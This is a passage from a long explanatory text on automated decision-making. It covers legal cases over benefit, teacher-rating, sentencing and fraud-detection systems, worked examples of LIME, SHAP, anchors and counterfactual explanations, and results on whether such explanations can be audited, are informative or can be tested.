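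Litigation uncovered two errors. The software vendor had mistakenly used a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes problems. It had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which produced incorrect results for hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours. An explanation based on the algorithm's published design would have misdescribed how the software reached their results, because the software did not follow that design. State courts blocked the system, and a judge struck it down in 2018 because the state had not given the public proper notice of the new rule, rather than because of the errors.

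### Formulas fitted to old data

Idaho sets a yearly budget for each adult with developmental disabilities who receives care at home or in the community. An assessor fills in a form about the person's needs, and when the case arose, the state's software calculated the budget from the answers. It started from a fixed sum and adjusted it for each answer. For one participant, K.C., the software started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then made further adjustments.

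The model was about as readable as a model gets, and participants received a copy of the calculation, but the notices did not explain why a budget had fallen since the previous year. Participants also could not tell whether the dollar amounts were sound. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes what the participants' lawyers found when they questioned the state's analysts.

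The state started with 3,512 participant records from 2009 and 2010 and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Many others had identity numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems, or implausible entries such as a budget of $24 million. The statistical software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original set. Nobody investigated at the time why it had rejected the last few hundred. One region of the state was substantially underrepresented.

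The state argued that the remaining sample was still statistically significant. The judge replied that so many known errors suggested both unknown errors and poor quality control. The state's own staff estimated that the formula gave 10% to 15% of participants too little. Before the state abolished a form of human review, reviewers raised 62% of the budgets they reviewed. That figure overstates the error rate for all participants, because people with a bad budget are more likely to ask for a review.

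The state knew it should recalculate the formula every year but had not done so. It had never counted how many people received too little. A program manager testified that the state had meant to test the formula regularly, but that lawyers had advised it to stop all testing and improvement during the lawsuit.

Mistakes could also occur before the software ran. Assessors copied scores by hand from a booklet of about 20 pages onto worksheets, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The state barred the booklet from appeal hearings because its publisher feared financial loss if people copied it. The judge applied the *Mathews* due process test and held the ban unconstitutional because participants could not prove an error in a document they were not allowed to use.

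The court held that the formula's unreliability itself violated due process. It ordered the state to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers on a plan to improve and regularly test the formula, and to write down the standard for appeals. Under the later settlement, participants can copy the booklet their assessor filled in, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*.

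The dispute over secrecy arose again when the publisher of a new assessment tool would not let benefit recipients see the manual. A magistrate judge ruled that keeping it from them throughout the process "defies logic", according to the ACLU of Idaho, which represented the participants. The ACLU also says in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the state has still not introduced a fair replacement, and that the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work.

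Houston's school district could not inspect the workings of a model it used to rate teachers. From 2011 to 2015 it based ratings partly on EVAAS, which it licensed from the software company SAS. EVAAS compared the improvement in a teacher's pupils' test scores with the state average and divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. Teachers who scored below −2 received the lowest of five ratings. The district aimed to remove 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective, according to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas.

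SAS kept its code secret from the district as well as from teachers. The district admitted that it had never audited the scores or paid anyone else to. An expert for the teachers received far more access to the code than any teacher had, and still could not reproduce the scores.

Correcting a mistake was difficult too. The district told teachers that changing one person's data meant paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might alter everyone else's score. A teacher would need the data behind all the scores to verify one of them. A tiny error could matter, because a drop from −1.99 to −2.01 put a teacher in the lowest category.

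Judge Stephen Smith allowed the teachers' claim about the accuracy of the calculation to go ahead, because they had no way to check that SAS had applied its own method correctly to the right data. He rejected their separate challenge to the method itself, because the Constitution requires only a rational connection between the scores and good teaching, so a government may use "blunt tools".

For the first point, Smith relied on an older case in which the government had dismissed two air traffic controllers for drug use. Their urine samples were destroyed before the controllers could have them retested. An appeals court held that a description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute for the samples. For an automated decision, the equivalent would be the stored inputs and a working copy of the system version that used them.

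The court refused to end the case before trial, but its opinion does not show that any teacher's score was wrong. The two sides settled in October 2017, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that the teachers could not verify. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said this ended such dismissals in practice because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

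### Rulings by judges who never saw the model

Smith's opinion mentions *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed the use of a secret score in sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, in a case connected with a drive-by shooting. COMPAS, a commercial tool for estimating the risk of reoffending, rated him high-risk. The trial judge referred to the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison.

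The company that made COMPAS would not disclose how it weighted its inputs. Loomis argued that this prevented him from challenging the score's accuracy. The court replied that he could check the inputs, which came from his own answers and public records, and that the score had not determined the sentence. It did require that future reports to sentencing judges carry written warnings:

- the maker's trade secrets prevent disclosure of how the tool calculates its scores
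- the scores describe groups of offenders rather than individuals
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population
- some studies had questioned whether it rates minority offenders as high-risk disproportionately often
- the tool needs monitoring and updating as populations change

One of the judges, Shirley Abrahamson, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers. The court had also refused to let the tool's maker file a brief. We therefore learn from *Loomis* what one court would tolerate, but almost nothing about why COMPAS gave Loomis a high score. Checking the inputs would not catch coding errors like those in Arkansas.

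A Dutch court had equally little information about a system called SyRI, but it ruled the other way. SyRI let public bodies combine data on matters such as work, taxes, benefits, housing and debts to identify people who might be committing fraud. Campaigners and two individuals sued the state, which refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, partly because fraudsters might adapt to them. The state also said that SyRI did not use self-learning methods.

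In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague said that it could not verify the state's description of SyRI. It held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life because it provided too little transparency and too few safeguards for anyone to check such an intrusive system. The relevant provisions lost their binding effect, and the state did not appeal. The judges did not have to decide whether SyRI's flags were accurate or discriminatory, and their ruling contains no evidence on either question.

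### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of being wrong. The model had learned from earlier correct and incorrect applications. The riskiest applications went to an employee for checking, but according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the employee was not told why the model had picked them.

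In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), reported that the model had used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an indicator of risk from March 2016 to October 2018. The AP held this to be unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data. Someone who examined only the model in use in 2019 would have missed the indicator.

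The model influenced whom officials checked, but much of the harm came from the repayment demands and fraud accusations that followed. Under a strict reading of the law, a family that could not prove it had paid a small part of its childcare costs could have to repay the entire benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Officials also treated many parents as fraudsters on thin evidence. These practices began before the model and would have ruined families however officials had selected them.

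A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath. Its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed the government, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the next month and promised affected parents at least €30,000 each. An audit of the risk model alone would have found the nationality indicator but missed most of the failures the committee identified.

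### Uber's automatic deactivations

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber €824,990,000 over decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber had broken the GDPR's prohibition on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

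The AP found a "complete absence of human intervention" in two kinds of decision by Uber, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber temporarily deactivated drivers it suspected of fraud, and it temporarily or permanently deactivated drivers with low customer ratings. CNIL, the French data protection authority, had received the original complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers and worked with the AP on the case.

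Uber denies part of this. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that low ratings had led to the deactivation of only 126 drivers in Europe in 2021 (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The AP has not published its own count of everyone affected, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

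Courts in Amsterdam had already considered whether humans made Uber's decisions, and their answers depended heavily on what the parties put forward. In one 2021 case, Uber said that an "Operational Risk team" decided to end a driver's access after its software signalled possible fraud. EU Law Analysis (2021) notes that Dutch civil procedure lets a court accept a statement that the other side does not properly contest, and the court accepted this one.

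In April 2021 the same court published an order for Uber to reinstate six drivers because the decisions to remove them had rested solely on automated processing (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate drivers wrongly accused of fraudulent activity*, 2021). Uber had not appeared to defend that case. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at the evidence about the risk team and found, in several drivers' cases, that Uber had not shown that its staff's role was more than symbolic.

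Uber's account of the team concerned the final removal of suspected fraudsters, while the AP's finding on fraud concerns temporary suspensions, which could come earlier and without the team, so the two do not necessarily contradict each other. The clearest conflict is over permanent removal for low ratings. The best evidence on that point would be records showing who opened each file, when, and how often they overruled the software. The appeal may test whatever records exist.

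### What the cases can and cannot establish

Compelled disclosure is a good way to find out what an operator knew and what it failed to check. People or documents revealed the Houston district's missing audits, the discarded Idaho records and the Australian legal advice, none of which could have been found by testing the software. Lawyers can also ask an engineer, a manager and an outside expert the same question and compare their answers.

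A court case is expensive, and someone has to bring it. The Idaho court awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers about $400,000 for four years' work, including their investigation of the formula. Many of the people affected could not have brought a case themselves. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and a state official said she knew of nothing the state did to ensure that people without help could appeal. The systems that reach court are those that harmed people who found a lawyer, a union or a campaign group, so we can't use them to estimate how often automated decisions go wrong in general.

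Courts also stop investigating once they can decide the legal question. The Arkansas judge could strike down the algorithm for lack of public notice without deciding whether the hours it allotted were adequate. Settlements end an investigation earlier. A lawsuit can also discourage the testing that would show whether a system works, as happened in Idaho because of legal advice.

By the time a court or regulator rules on a system, the system has usually changed or been withdrawn. Houston had dropped EVAAS a year before the judgment. According to Vimal (2026), the AP says Uber has stopped the violations, and Uber complains that the regulator examined policies the company had abandoned years ago. The findings still hold for drivers who lost income in 2018 and may now seek compensation, but a driver whom Uber suspended in 2026 would need evidence about the version of the system and the staff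 involved that year.

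## How explanations are calculated and what can be proved about them

Few people who challenge a decision get to question the analysts behind the formula, as the Idaho plaintiffs' lawyers did. An organisation with a complex model is more likely to give reasons calculated by a post-hoc method. Four well-known methods are LIME, SHAP, anchors and counterfactual explanations. Each is based on how the model's output changes when parts of a person's file change. But they vary the file in different ways and can give different reasons for the same refusal.

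The example lender has only four scores, few enough to work through by hand. An applicant scores 80 with neither a short residence nor an unpaid debt, 70 with only a short residence, 60 with only an unpaid debt, and 30 with both.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* The method treats the lender's model, *f*, as a sealed box and builds a simple model, *g*, that imitates it close to one person's file:

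1. Describe the file as a list of yes/no items that a person can read.
2. Make many altered copies by switching items at random.
3. Run *f* on every copy.
4. Give each copy *z* a weight, π(*z*), that falls with its distance *D* from the original file.
5. Choose a few items and fit *g*, a weighted sum of them, to the outputs.

In symbols, LIME looks for the *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² + Ω(*g*), where π(*z*) = exp(−*D*² / σ²)

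The first term measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near the file. Ω penalises explanations that are too long to read, and σ sets how fast the weights fall with distance.

The example lender has only four possible files, so sampling is unnecessary. If all four count equally, the best-fitting sum starts at 85, takes off 30 for the debt and takes off 20 for the short residence. It gives our applicant 35 instead of 30, because a plain sum cannot represent the extra 20 points lost when both problems occur. If a file differing in one item counts half as much as the applicant's own, and the file differing in both counts a quarter as much, the deductions become about 33 and 23. As the weight on the other files approaches zero, the deductions approach 40 and 30, which are the gains from clearing each problem alone. These differences come entirely from the user's choice of σ, since the model stays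 the same.

Larger models require sampling, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrates that this makes the explanation uncertain. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this noise, but they acknowledged that if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the file, there may be no faithful weighted sum. An operator can at least measure how well *g* fits the copies and report the result.

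LIME can be very good at exposing a faulty model. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a program that sorted online posts about atheism and Christianity with 94% accuracy, a figure that would have given a developer no reason to suspect a problem. LIME's explanation for one post showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

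### SHAP and the choice of comparison

SHAP uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied it to models in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The players are the inputs, and the winnings are the gap between the person's score and a reference score. Start with the reference file, change its inputs one at a time to the person's own values, and record how far each change moves the score. The answer depends on the order of the changes, so SHAP averages over every order:

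φ(*j*) = Σ [ |*J*|! (*d* − |*J*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*J* with *j*) − *v*(*J*) ]

Here φ(*j*) is the figure for input *j*, *d* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set *J* of inputs other than *j*. *v*(*J*) is the average score when the inputs in *J* have the person's values and the rest have values from the reference group. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *J* come before *j*.

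The reference is an applicant with neither problem, who scores 80. Adding the debt first lowers the score from 80 to 60, a loss of 20. Adding it after the short residence lowers the score from 70 to 30, a loss of 40. The average loss is 30, so the debt's figure is −30. The short residence lowers the score by 10 points if it is added first and 30 if it is added second, so its figure is −20. Together, the two figures account for the full 50-point loss. SHAP splits the extra 20 points lost when both problems are present equally between them, which is one answer to the question a US lender faces when choosing its principal reasons.

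Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of figures of this additive kind has three properties: the figures add up to the output, a missing input gets zero, and an input's figure never falls when the model changes to give that input a larger effect. The proof determines how to calculate the figures once someone has chosen the reference group, but not which group to choose.

Suppose that 60 of every 100 applicants have neither problem, 20 have only a short residence, 15 have only a debt and 5 have both. The same refusal then has several correct SHAP explanations:

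| Reference group | Its average score | Unpaid debt | Short residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 80 | −30 | −20 |
| Short residence only | 70 | −40 | 0 |
| Unpaid debt only | 60 | 0 | −30 |
| All 100 applicants | 72.5 | −26 | −16.5 |

An input that the applicant shares with the whole reference group gets zero, even if the refusal depended on it. This affects adverse action notices because the official interpretations let a US lender compare an applicant with people who only just passed. The lowest passing score here is 60, so a lender that used SHAP for this comparison would give short residence as its only reason. If the lender compared the applicant with everyone, which the interpretations also allow, it would list the debt first.

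*Do not explain without context* (2021) found the same dependence in a credit-scoring model. It explained one applicant's result by comparison with all applicants, with people who had defaulted and with people who had repaid, and the importance of each input depended on the comparison group. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) interprets SHAP figures as explaining why the model gave this output rather than the average. It points out that the average may match no possible case, as in the earlier example, where nobody can score 72.5.

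*The Explanation Game* (2019) recommends that the person receiving the explanation choose the comparison to fit the question they want answered. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) calls the usual choice "arbitrary" and suggests comparing a person's file with counterfactual versions of it. In the example, these are the versions with one problem cleared, and weighting them equally gives −20 for the debt and −15 for the short residence.

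The operator must also decide whether to explain the score or the yes/no outcome. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, and SHAP compares the applicant with one who has neither problem, it assigns −½ to each problem, so the debt no longer looks more important than the address.

### Anchors and counterfactuals

An anchor is a rule that nearly guarantees the decision. Two numbers describe a rule *R*:

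- coverage = the share of all people who satisfy *R*
- precision = the share of those people who get the same decision as the person in question

Among the 100 applicants above, the rule "has an unpaid debt" covers 20 people, but the lender refuses only 5 of them, so its precision is 25%. The rule "has an unpaid debt and under a year at the address" covers 5 people and has a precision of 100%. The second rule is the useful anchor because it shows that the refusal required both problems, which the SHAP figures do not show.

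A counterfactual explanation should ideally give the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Formally, this is the change *v* with the smallest size ‖*v*‖ for which the model decides differently about *x* + *v* than about *x*. Our applicant has two valid counterfactuals, clearing the debt and completing a year at the address. They are the same size if we count the number of items changed. If we measure months of waiting or dollars spent instead, one will be smaller, and which one depends on how large the debt is and how long the applicant has lived there.

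A lender that reports only one counterfactual can mislead without giving false information. An applicant told only that more time at their address would have changed the decision may wait for months when paying a small debt would have been enough. If the debt belongs to someone else with the same name, the applicant won't learn that it is on their file. Both pieces of advice apply only to the version of the system that produced them, since retraining can change the answer.

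### Identical figures from different models

SHAP figures look as though they should reveal what would happen if the applicant paid the debt, but they do not. Compare the example lender with a second lender that also approves scores of 50 or more:

| On the applicant's file | Example lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 80 | 80 |
| Short residence only | 70 | 40 |
| Unpaid debt only | 60 | 30 |
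| Both problems | 30 | 30 |

SHAP gives −30 for the debt and −20 for the short residence at both lenders, compared with an applicant who has neither problem. The example lender would approve the applicant if they cleared either problem, but the second lender would refuse them again if they cleared only one. An applicant who receives the score and the SHAP figures cannot tell whether clearing one problem would be enough.

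Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; journal version 2024). Their theorems cover any attribution method that is complete, meaning that its figures add up to the difference from the reference, and linear, meaning that when inputs do not interact, each gets the figure it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, meet both conditions. The theorems also require a rich class of models, a condition that neural networks usually satisfy. They show that for any figure an input could be given, and any pattern of behaviour close to the person's file, some model in the class has both.

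Someone who sees only the figure therefore cannot reliably tell whether raising an input would raise or lower the score. We can measure a test of that question by adding the proportion of rising cases it gets right to the proportion of falling cases it gets right. A coin toss gets a total of 1, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no test based on these figures can guarantee a higher total.

This is a worst-case result, and a lender's own model may not be the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also examined a family of very simple curves, *ax*ⁿ − *x*, with *a* drawn at random. Under the conditions they set, the sign of the figure was wrong at least a quarter of the time. SHAP and Integrated Gradients also performed close to random guessing on neural networks they trained on real data.

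Their alternative is to choose a precise question and run the model repeatedly to answer it. For our applicant, one run without the debt returns 70. An applicant can't do this alone, but the lender can, and so can an authority with access to the version of the model that made the decision.

### When an explanation rules anything out

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2026, revised November 30), Günther, Szabados and colleagues ask more broadly whether an explanation reveals anything about how the model behaves on other files.

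The definition starts with *F*, the set of models the recipient thinks the lender might be using. Learning the score rules out every model that would have given a different one, and the rest form the set *F*(predict). The explanation may rule out more, leaving *F*(explain). The explanation is informative if, on a random sample of other files, there is some chance that the models in *F*(explain) allow fewer patterns of outputs than those in *F*(predict). Otherwise, the recipient learns nothing about those files beyond what the score revealed.

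A faithful explanation can fail this test. For example, "The model's output was 30" is an accurate account of a score of 30, but it doesn't rule anything out.

Günther and colleagues proved that common explanations fail too if models can be arbitrarily complex. For any finite list of other people, we can alter any model that gives our applicant the right score so that it produces the lender's explanation while everyone on the list keeps the same score. The explanation is therefore compatible with every possible pattern of decisions about those people.

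For SHAP, the alteration exploits how the method mixes files. The figures depend on the overall average score and on the scores of files that share at least one exact value with the applicant's. A decision tree, which sorts people through a series of yes/no questions, can separate those files from everyone on the list if it is deep enough. Mixing files can also create people who could not exist, such as a 25-year-old with 20 years in the same job. In one of the paper's examples, the two inputs are always equal in real data, so the model's scores for unequal inputs can produce any achievable SHAP figures without affecting any real person.

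Collecting more explanations does not help, because the negative results also hold for any finite number of them. What helps is a limit on the model's complexity or, for some methods, a stronger guarantee about the explanation:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the slope of the score at the person's file) | Smooth functions in general, even with limited slopes | Functions whose slope is limited and cannot change abruptly |
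| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor | Trees of any depth, if precision is between 0 and 100% | Trees of limited depth; trees of any depth if precision is 100% |
| Counterfactual | Deep trees and continuous functions, if a nearer counterfactual may exist | Trees of limited depth; deep trees and continuous functions if it is certainly the nearest |

A tree of depth *K* has at most 2ᴷ endpoints, so depth 3 allows 8 and depth 10 allows 1,024. Once a sample of people with different scores has used all the endpoints, the tree has none left to fit an arbitrary explanation. A nearest counterfactual is informative because everyone closer to the applicant than the counterfactual is must get the same decision as the applicant. Most software searches for a close counterfactual without proving that it is the closest, so this guarantee is rare.

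A limit on how fast the score can change also makes a counterfactual informative about similar cases, if the lender reports the counterfactual's score. Suppose a lender guarantees that its score never changes by more than one point per $100 of income, and tells an applicant that a certain higher income would have scored 60. With everything else the same, any income within $1,000 of that figure would have scored at least 50. Without the guarantee, the applicant would know the score only for that exact income.

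A refusal letter would have to state the limit along with the explanation, because the recipient has to know about it. Even then, an informative explanation may not answer the person's question. For example, someone who knows that the lender uses only two yes/no items can deduce from the SHAP figures that an applicant with only a debt scores exactly 10 points lower than one with only a short residence. This rules out many models, but it is true of both lenders in the previous table, and the person would need to act differently depending on which lender it was.

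The theorems concern tabular data and what a recipient can conclude with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations could make some models much less likely without ruling them out, and they accept that explanations are useful for debugging. A developer who sees a suspicious LIME result can test the model, but a refused applicant usually has only the refusal letter.

### Checking a company's explanations from outside

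The discussion so far has assumed that the organisation calculates its explanations honestly. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) asked in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* whether customers could detect invented explanations by pooling the decisions and explanations they had received.

An explanation here consists of a region around the person's file and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model's decisions inside that region. The group can test the rule by finding other members whose files fall in the region and checking whether their decisions match it. This is easy for the anchor that combines both problems, because its region holds 5% of applicants, so 1,000 pooled files would provide about 50 test cases.

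The number of files required grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of people in the smallest region. If that region holds one person in ten million, the group would need millions of files. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that no checking procedure can do much better than this rate in general, and described one that comes close to it.

Regions can be that small when a model has many inputs. In one constructed example, the data lie on three nested spheres and the model treats the middle sphere differently from the other two. A straight-line rule for a point on the outer sphere either is wrong for at least a sixth of the people in its region or has a region that holds at most a 3^(1−*d*) share of the population, where *d* is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that is about one person in 1.2 billion. Real credit data may not look like this. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept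 that outsiders can audit anchors on tables with few inputs. Their framework leaves out SHAP because SHAP's figures do not correspond to a region.

*XAudit* (2022) gives a more hopeful result for a different task, in which the auditor uses explanations to examine the model rather than checking the explanations. In its experiments, explanations considerably reduced the average number of queries an audit needed, though the worst cases remained bad. It leaves audits with approximate or incorrect explanations to later work, so it offers little protection against a company that invents its explanations.

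Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that somebody needs access to the model itself. The procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which a company hands protected material to an authority or court, could provide that access without making the model public.

### From an error nearby to an error in the decision

An explanation can be accurate and informative and still look absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues found such a case by training a decision tree on 800 German credit records. The tree rejected an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382, even though asking for more should not make a loan easier to get.

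If both requests deserve the same answer, the model is wrong about one of them, but the mistake may be the approval at 1,382. The applicant therefore can't take this as proof that the refusal was wrong.

Freiesleben and colleagues show this with a model that has one input, *x*, between 0 and 1. The true chance of repayment equals *x*, and the lender approves anyone whose estimated chance is above 0.5. The model wrongly estimates the chance as 2*x* for values below 0.5. Someone at 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is correctly refused, but someone at 0.26 gets an estimate of 0.52 and is wrongly approved. A counterfactual for the first person exposes this fault in the model, even though the refusal was correct.

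They distinguish four kinds of error, from the strongest ground for reversing a decision to the weakest:

| Their name for it | What is wrong | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges the person, who would in fact repay | Further evidence about the person |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision misjudges what the person's inputs warrant | Wrong input data; equally good models that disagree |
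| Somewhere contestability | A decision about some similar file is wrong | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | An estimate for some similar file is wrong | A LIME figure that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |

The last two are weak because almost every model makes errors somewhere. They also assume the rule of thumb is sound, and ordinary intuitions often fail. For example, two nearly identical applicants can deserve different answers if one is 17 and the other is 18.

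Wrong input data is usually the strongest practical ground for challenging a refusal. If the applicant proves that the debt belongs to a namesake, the corrected file scores 70, and the lender can hardly defend the refusal without disputing its own model. The applicant needs to see the data the lender used and have the model run again on the corrected file. Explanations prove nothing about the decision, but they can help the applicant find the error. If a counterfactual mentions a debt, the applicant knows which entry to check.

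Applicants can also point to equally good models that disagree. Developers make arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random number that starts the process. Different choices produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose a lender trains 100 such models, and 70 refuse our applicant while 30 approve. If the input data are correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong whichever decision is right, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person.

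This lower bound is the smaller of the two shares, so it cannot exceed 50%. Even when disagreement shows that a refusal was close to arbitrary, it does not by itself show that approval was the better answer. The lender may also have a good reason to prefer its chosen model, in which case the others do not count equally. Lenders may object to the cost, since every model compared would have to meet the same fairness and accountability standards as the one in use.

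The remaining ground is evidence that the model did not use. A student flagged by cheating-detection software can produce dated drafts, and a loan applicant might produce a signed contract for a better job. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a decision-maker should consider such evidence because more information, if used as well as possible, cannot lead to more wrong decisions on average.

That guarantee holds for the number of wrong decisions when the threshold is a 50% chance of repayment, but not for every threshold. For example, a lender that requires 80% would approve a group whose members appear to have an 85% chance. If new evidence splits the group into one half at 95% and another at 75%, the lender will refuse the second half. Wrong decisions then rise from 15 per 100 people to 40, because most of those refused would have repaid. The total cost of errors still cannot rise if defaults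 are weighted against lost customers as the threshold implies, which at 80% means counting one default as four lost customers.

In practice, no model can weigh arbitrary new evidence, so the applicant has to explain why the evidence matters and a person at the lender has to judge it. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR's rights to contest a decision and express a point of view already support access to all three kinds of evidence, including some way to try alternative inputs, but the CJEU has not gone that far.

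### Models readable by design

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called for an end to post-hoc explanations in high-stakes decisions. Günther and colleagues quote her judgement that such explanations can be "misleading and often wrong". Rudin argued that an explanation which matched the model everywhere could replace it, and that any other explanation is wrong for some people, who cannot tell that theirs is wrong. She concluded that organisations should instead use models that people can read, such as short rule lists or scorecards.

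The usual objection to interpretable models is that they are less accurate. Lundberg and Lee wrote that complex models are often the most accurate on large modern datasets. Rudin disputed this for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as most credit files. One of Rudin's examples was a short list of rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicted rearrest in a Florida county about as accurately as COMPAS.

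Equally good models that disagree also support Rudin's argument. If many models fit the data about equally well, some of them may be simple, and a lender would lose little accuracy by choosing one of those. The lender can check this by training both simple and complex models on its own data. The argument is much weaker for images and free text, because individual pixels and words mean little by themselves.

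In the German credit experiment, a tree limited to three levels of questions was right 73% of the time, while a tree with no limit grew to 16 levels and was right 68% of the time. The test set had only 200 people, so the gap is ten people. About 70% of the applicants were good risks, so approving everyone would have done about as well as either tree. The comparison shows that extra complexity can make a model worse, but the unlimited tree was a deliberately overfitted baseline, not the kind of complex model a bank would choose.

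A second reply draws on Ribeiro and colleagues' point that people cannot understand a weighted sum when hundreds or thousands of inputs contribute to it, even if every weight is visible. Reading a model also does not reveal whether it is right. Idaho's care formula was a simple sum, but participants still could not tell whether its dollar amounts came from sound data.

The informativeness theorems support Rudin to some extent, since they show that explanations are guaranteed to be informative only when the model is simple in some respect. But a model can meet that condition and still be far too large to read. No applicant could take in a tree with 1,024 endpoints, yet its limited depth is enough to make a SHAP explanation informative. A lender could therefore keep such a model, publish a proven limit on its complexity and give explanations that rule something out. The theorems do not establish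 how much the explanations would rule out, so the lender would still have to test whether they answer its applicants' questions.

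## Tests of explanations for scoring models

A post-hoc explanation guarantees little unless the recipient knows a limit on the model's complexity. A tester can instead check the explanation by changing the inputs it names, running the model again and seeing whether the output changes as the explanation implies. The tester needs a working copy of the model version that made the decision, but does not need to understand how the model works.

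### Removing the named inputs, or keeping only those

Our applicant, with an unpaid debt and a short residence, scores 30, which is 50 points below a clean file. Let *s* be the number of points lost, so that a higher *s* means stronger support for the refusal. It is 0 with neither problem, 10 with only the short residence, 20 with only the debt and 50 with both. If *x* is the file and *R* is the set of inputs that the explanation names, two common measures are:

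- comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*)
- sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with only *R*)

Suppose the explanation is the debt. Removing the debt cuts the loss from 50 points to 10, so comprehensiveness is 40. Higher comprehensiveness is better, because it means the refusal depended more on that input. Keeping only the debt leaves a loss of 20 points, so sufficiency is 30. A low sufficiency figure is good, because it means the input reproduces most of the loss by itself. The short residence has a comprehensiveness of 30 and a sufficiency of 40, so the debt is the better single reason on both measures.

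A feature attribution makes a more exact claim, since it puts a number on each input. Infidelity measures how badly those numbers predict what the model does:

infidelity = E[ (φ · *I* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)])² ]

Here φ is the list of figures, *I* is a change the tester makes to the file, and E is the average over all the changes tried. For yes/no items, φ · *I* is simply the sum of the figures for the items removed. Lower is better. We can compare SHAP's figures for our applicant, 30 and 20, with the 40 and 30 that LIME approaches when it gives almost no weight to other files:

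| Removed from the file | Actual fall in points lost | SHAP's prediction | LIME's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid debt | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Short residence | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Both | 50 | 50 | 70 |

If the tester removes one problem at a time, LIME gets a perfect 0 and SHAP gets 100. If the tester also removes both together, the ranking reverses, with SHAP at about 67 and LIME at about 133.

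Different measures can also disagree. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a case with four yes/no inputs, which we can read as problems A to D on a file that loses 20 points. Removing only A lowers the loss by 12 points, only B by 3, only C by 2 and only D by 1. Each explanation gives every problem a figure, and the two problems with the largest figures count as its stated reasons.

| Figures for A, B, C, D | Reasons | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
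|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A and B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B and C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C and D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

In the last two rows, a file with only B and C loses 7 points and one with only C and D loses 6, so "B and C" scores better on sufficiency. But removing B and C leaves a loss of 5, while removing C and D leaves a loss of 1, so "C and D" scores better on comprehensiveness. The explanation with a perfect infidelity score ranks last on both of the other measures.

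### Three choices inside every test

Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight existing tests in a common form. Each one involves three choices:

- **Comparisons:** which altered files to run through the model
- **Assessment:** which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour
- **Aggregation:** how to combine the results into one number, such as an average or a correlation

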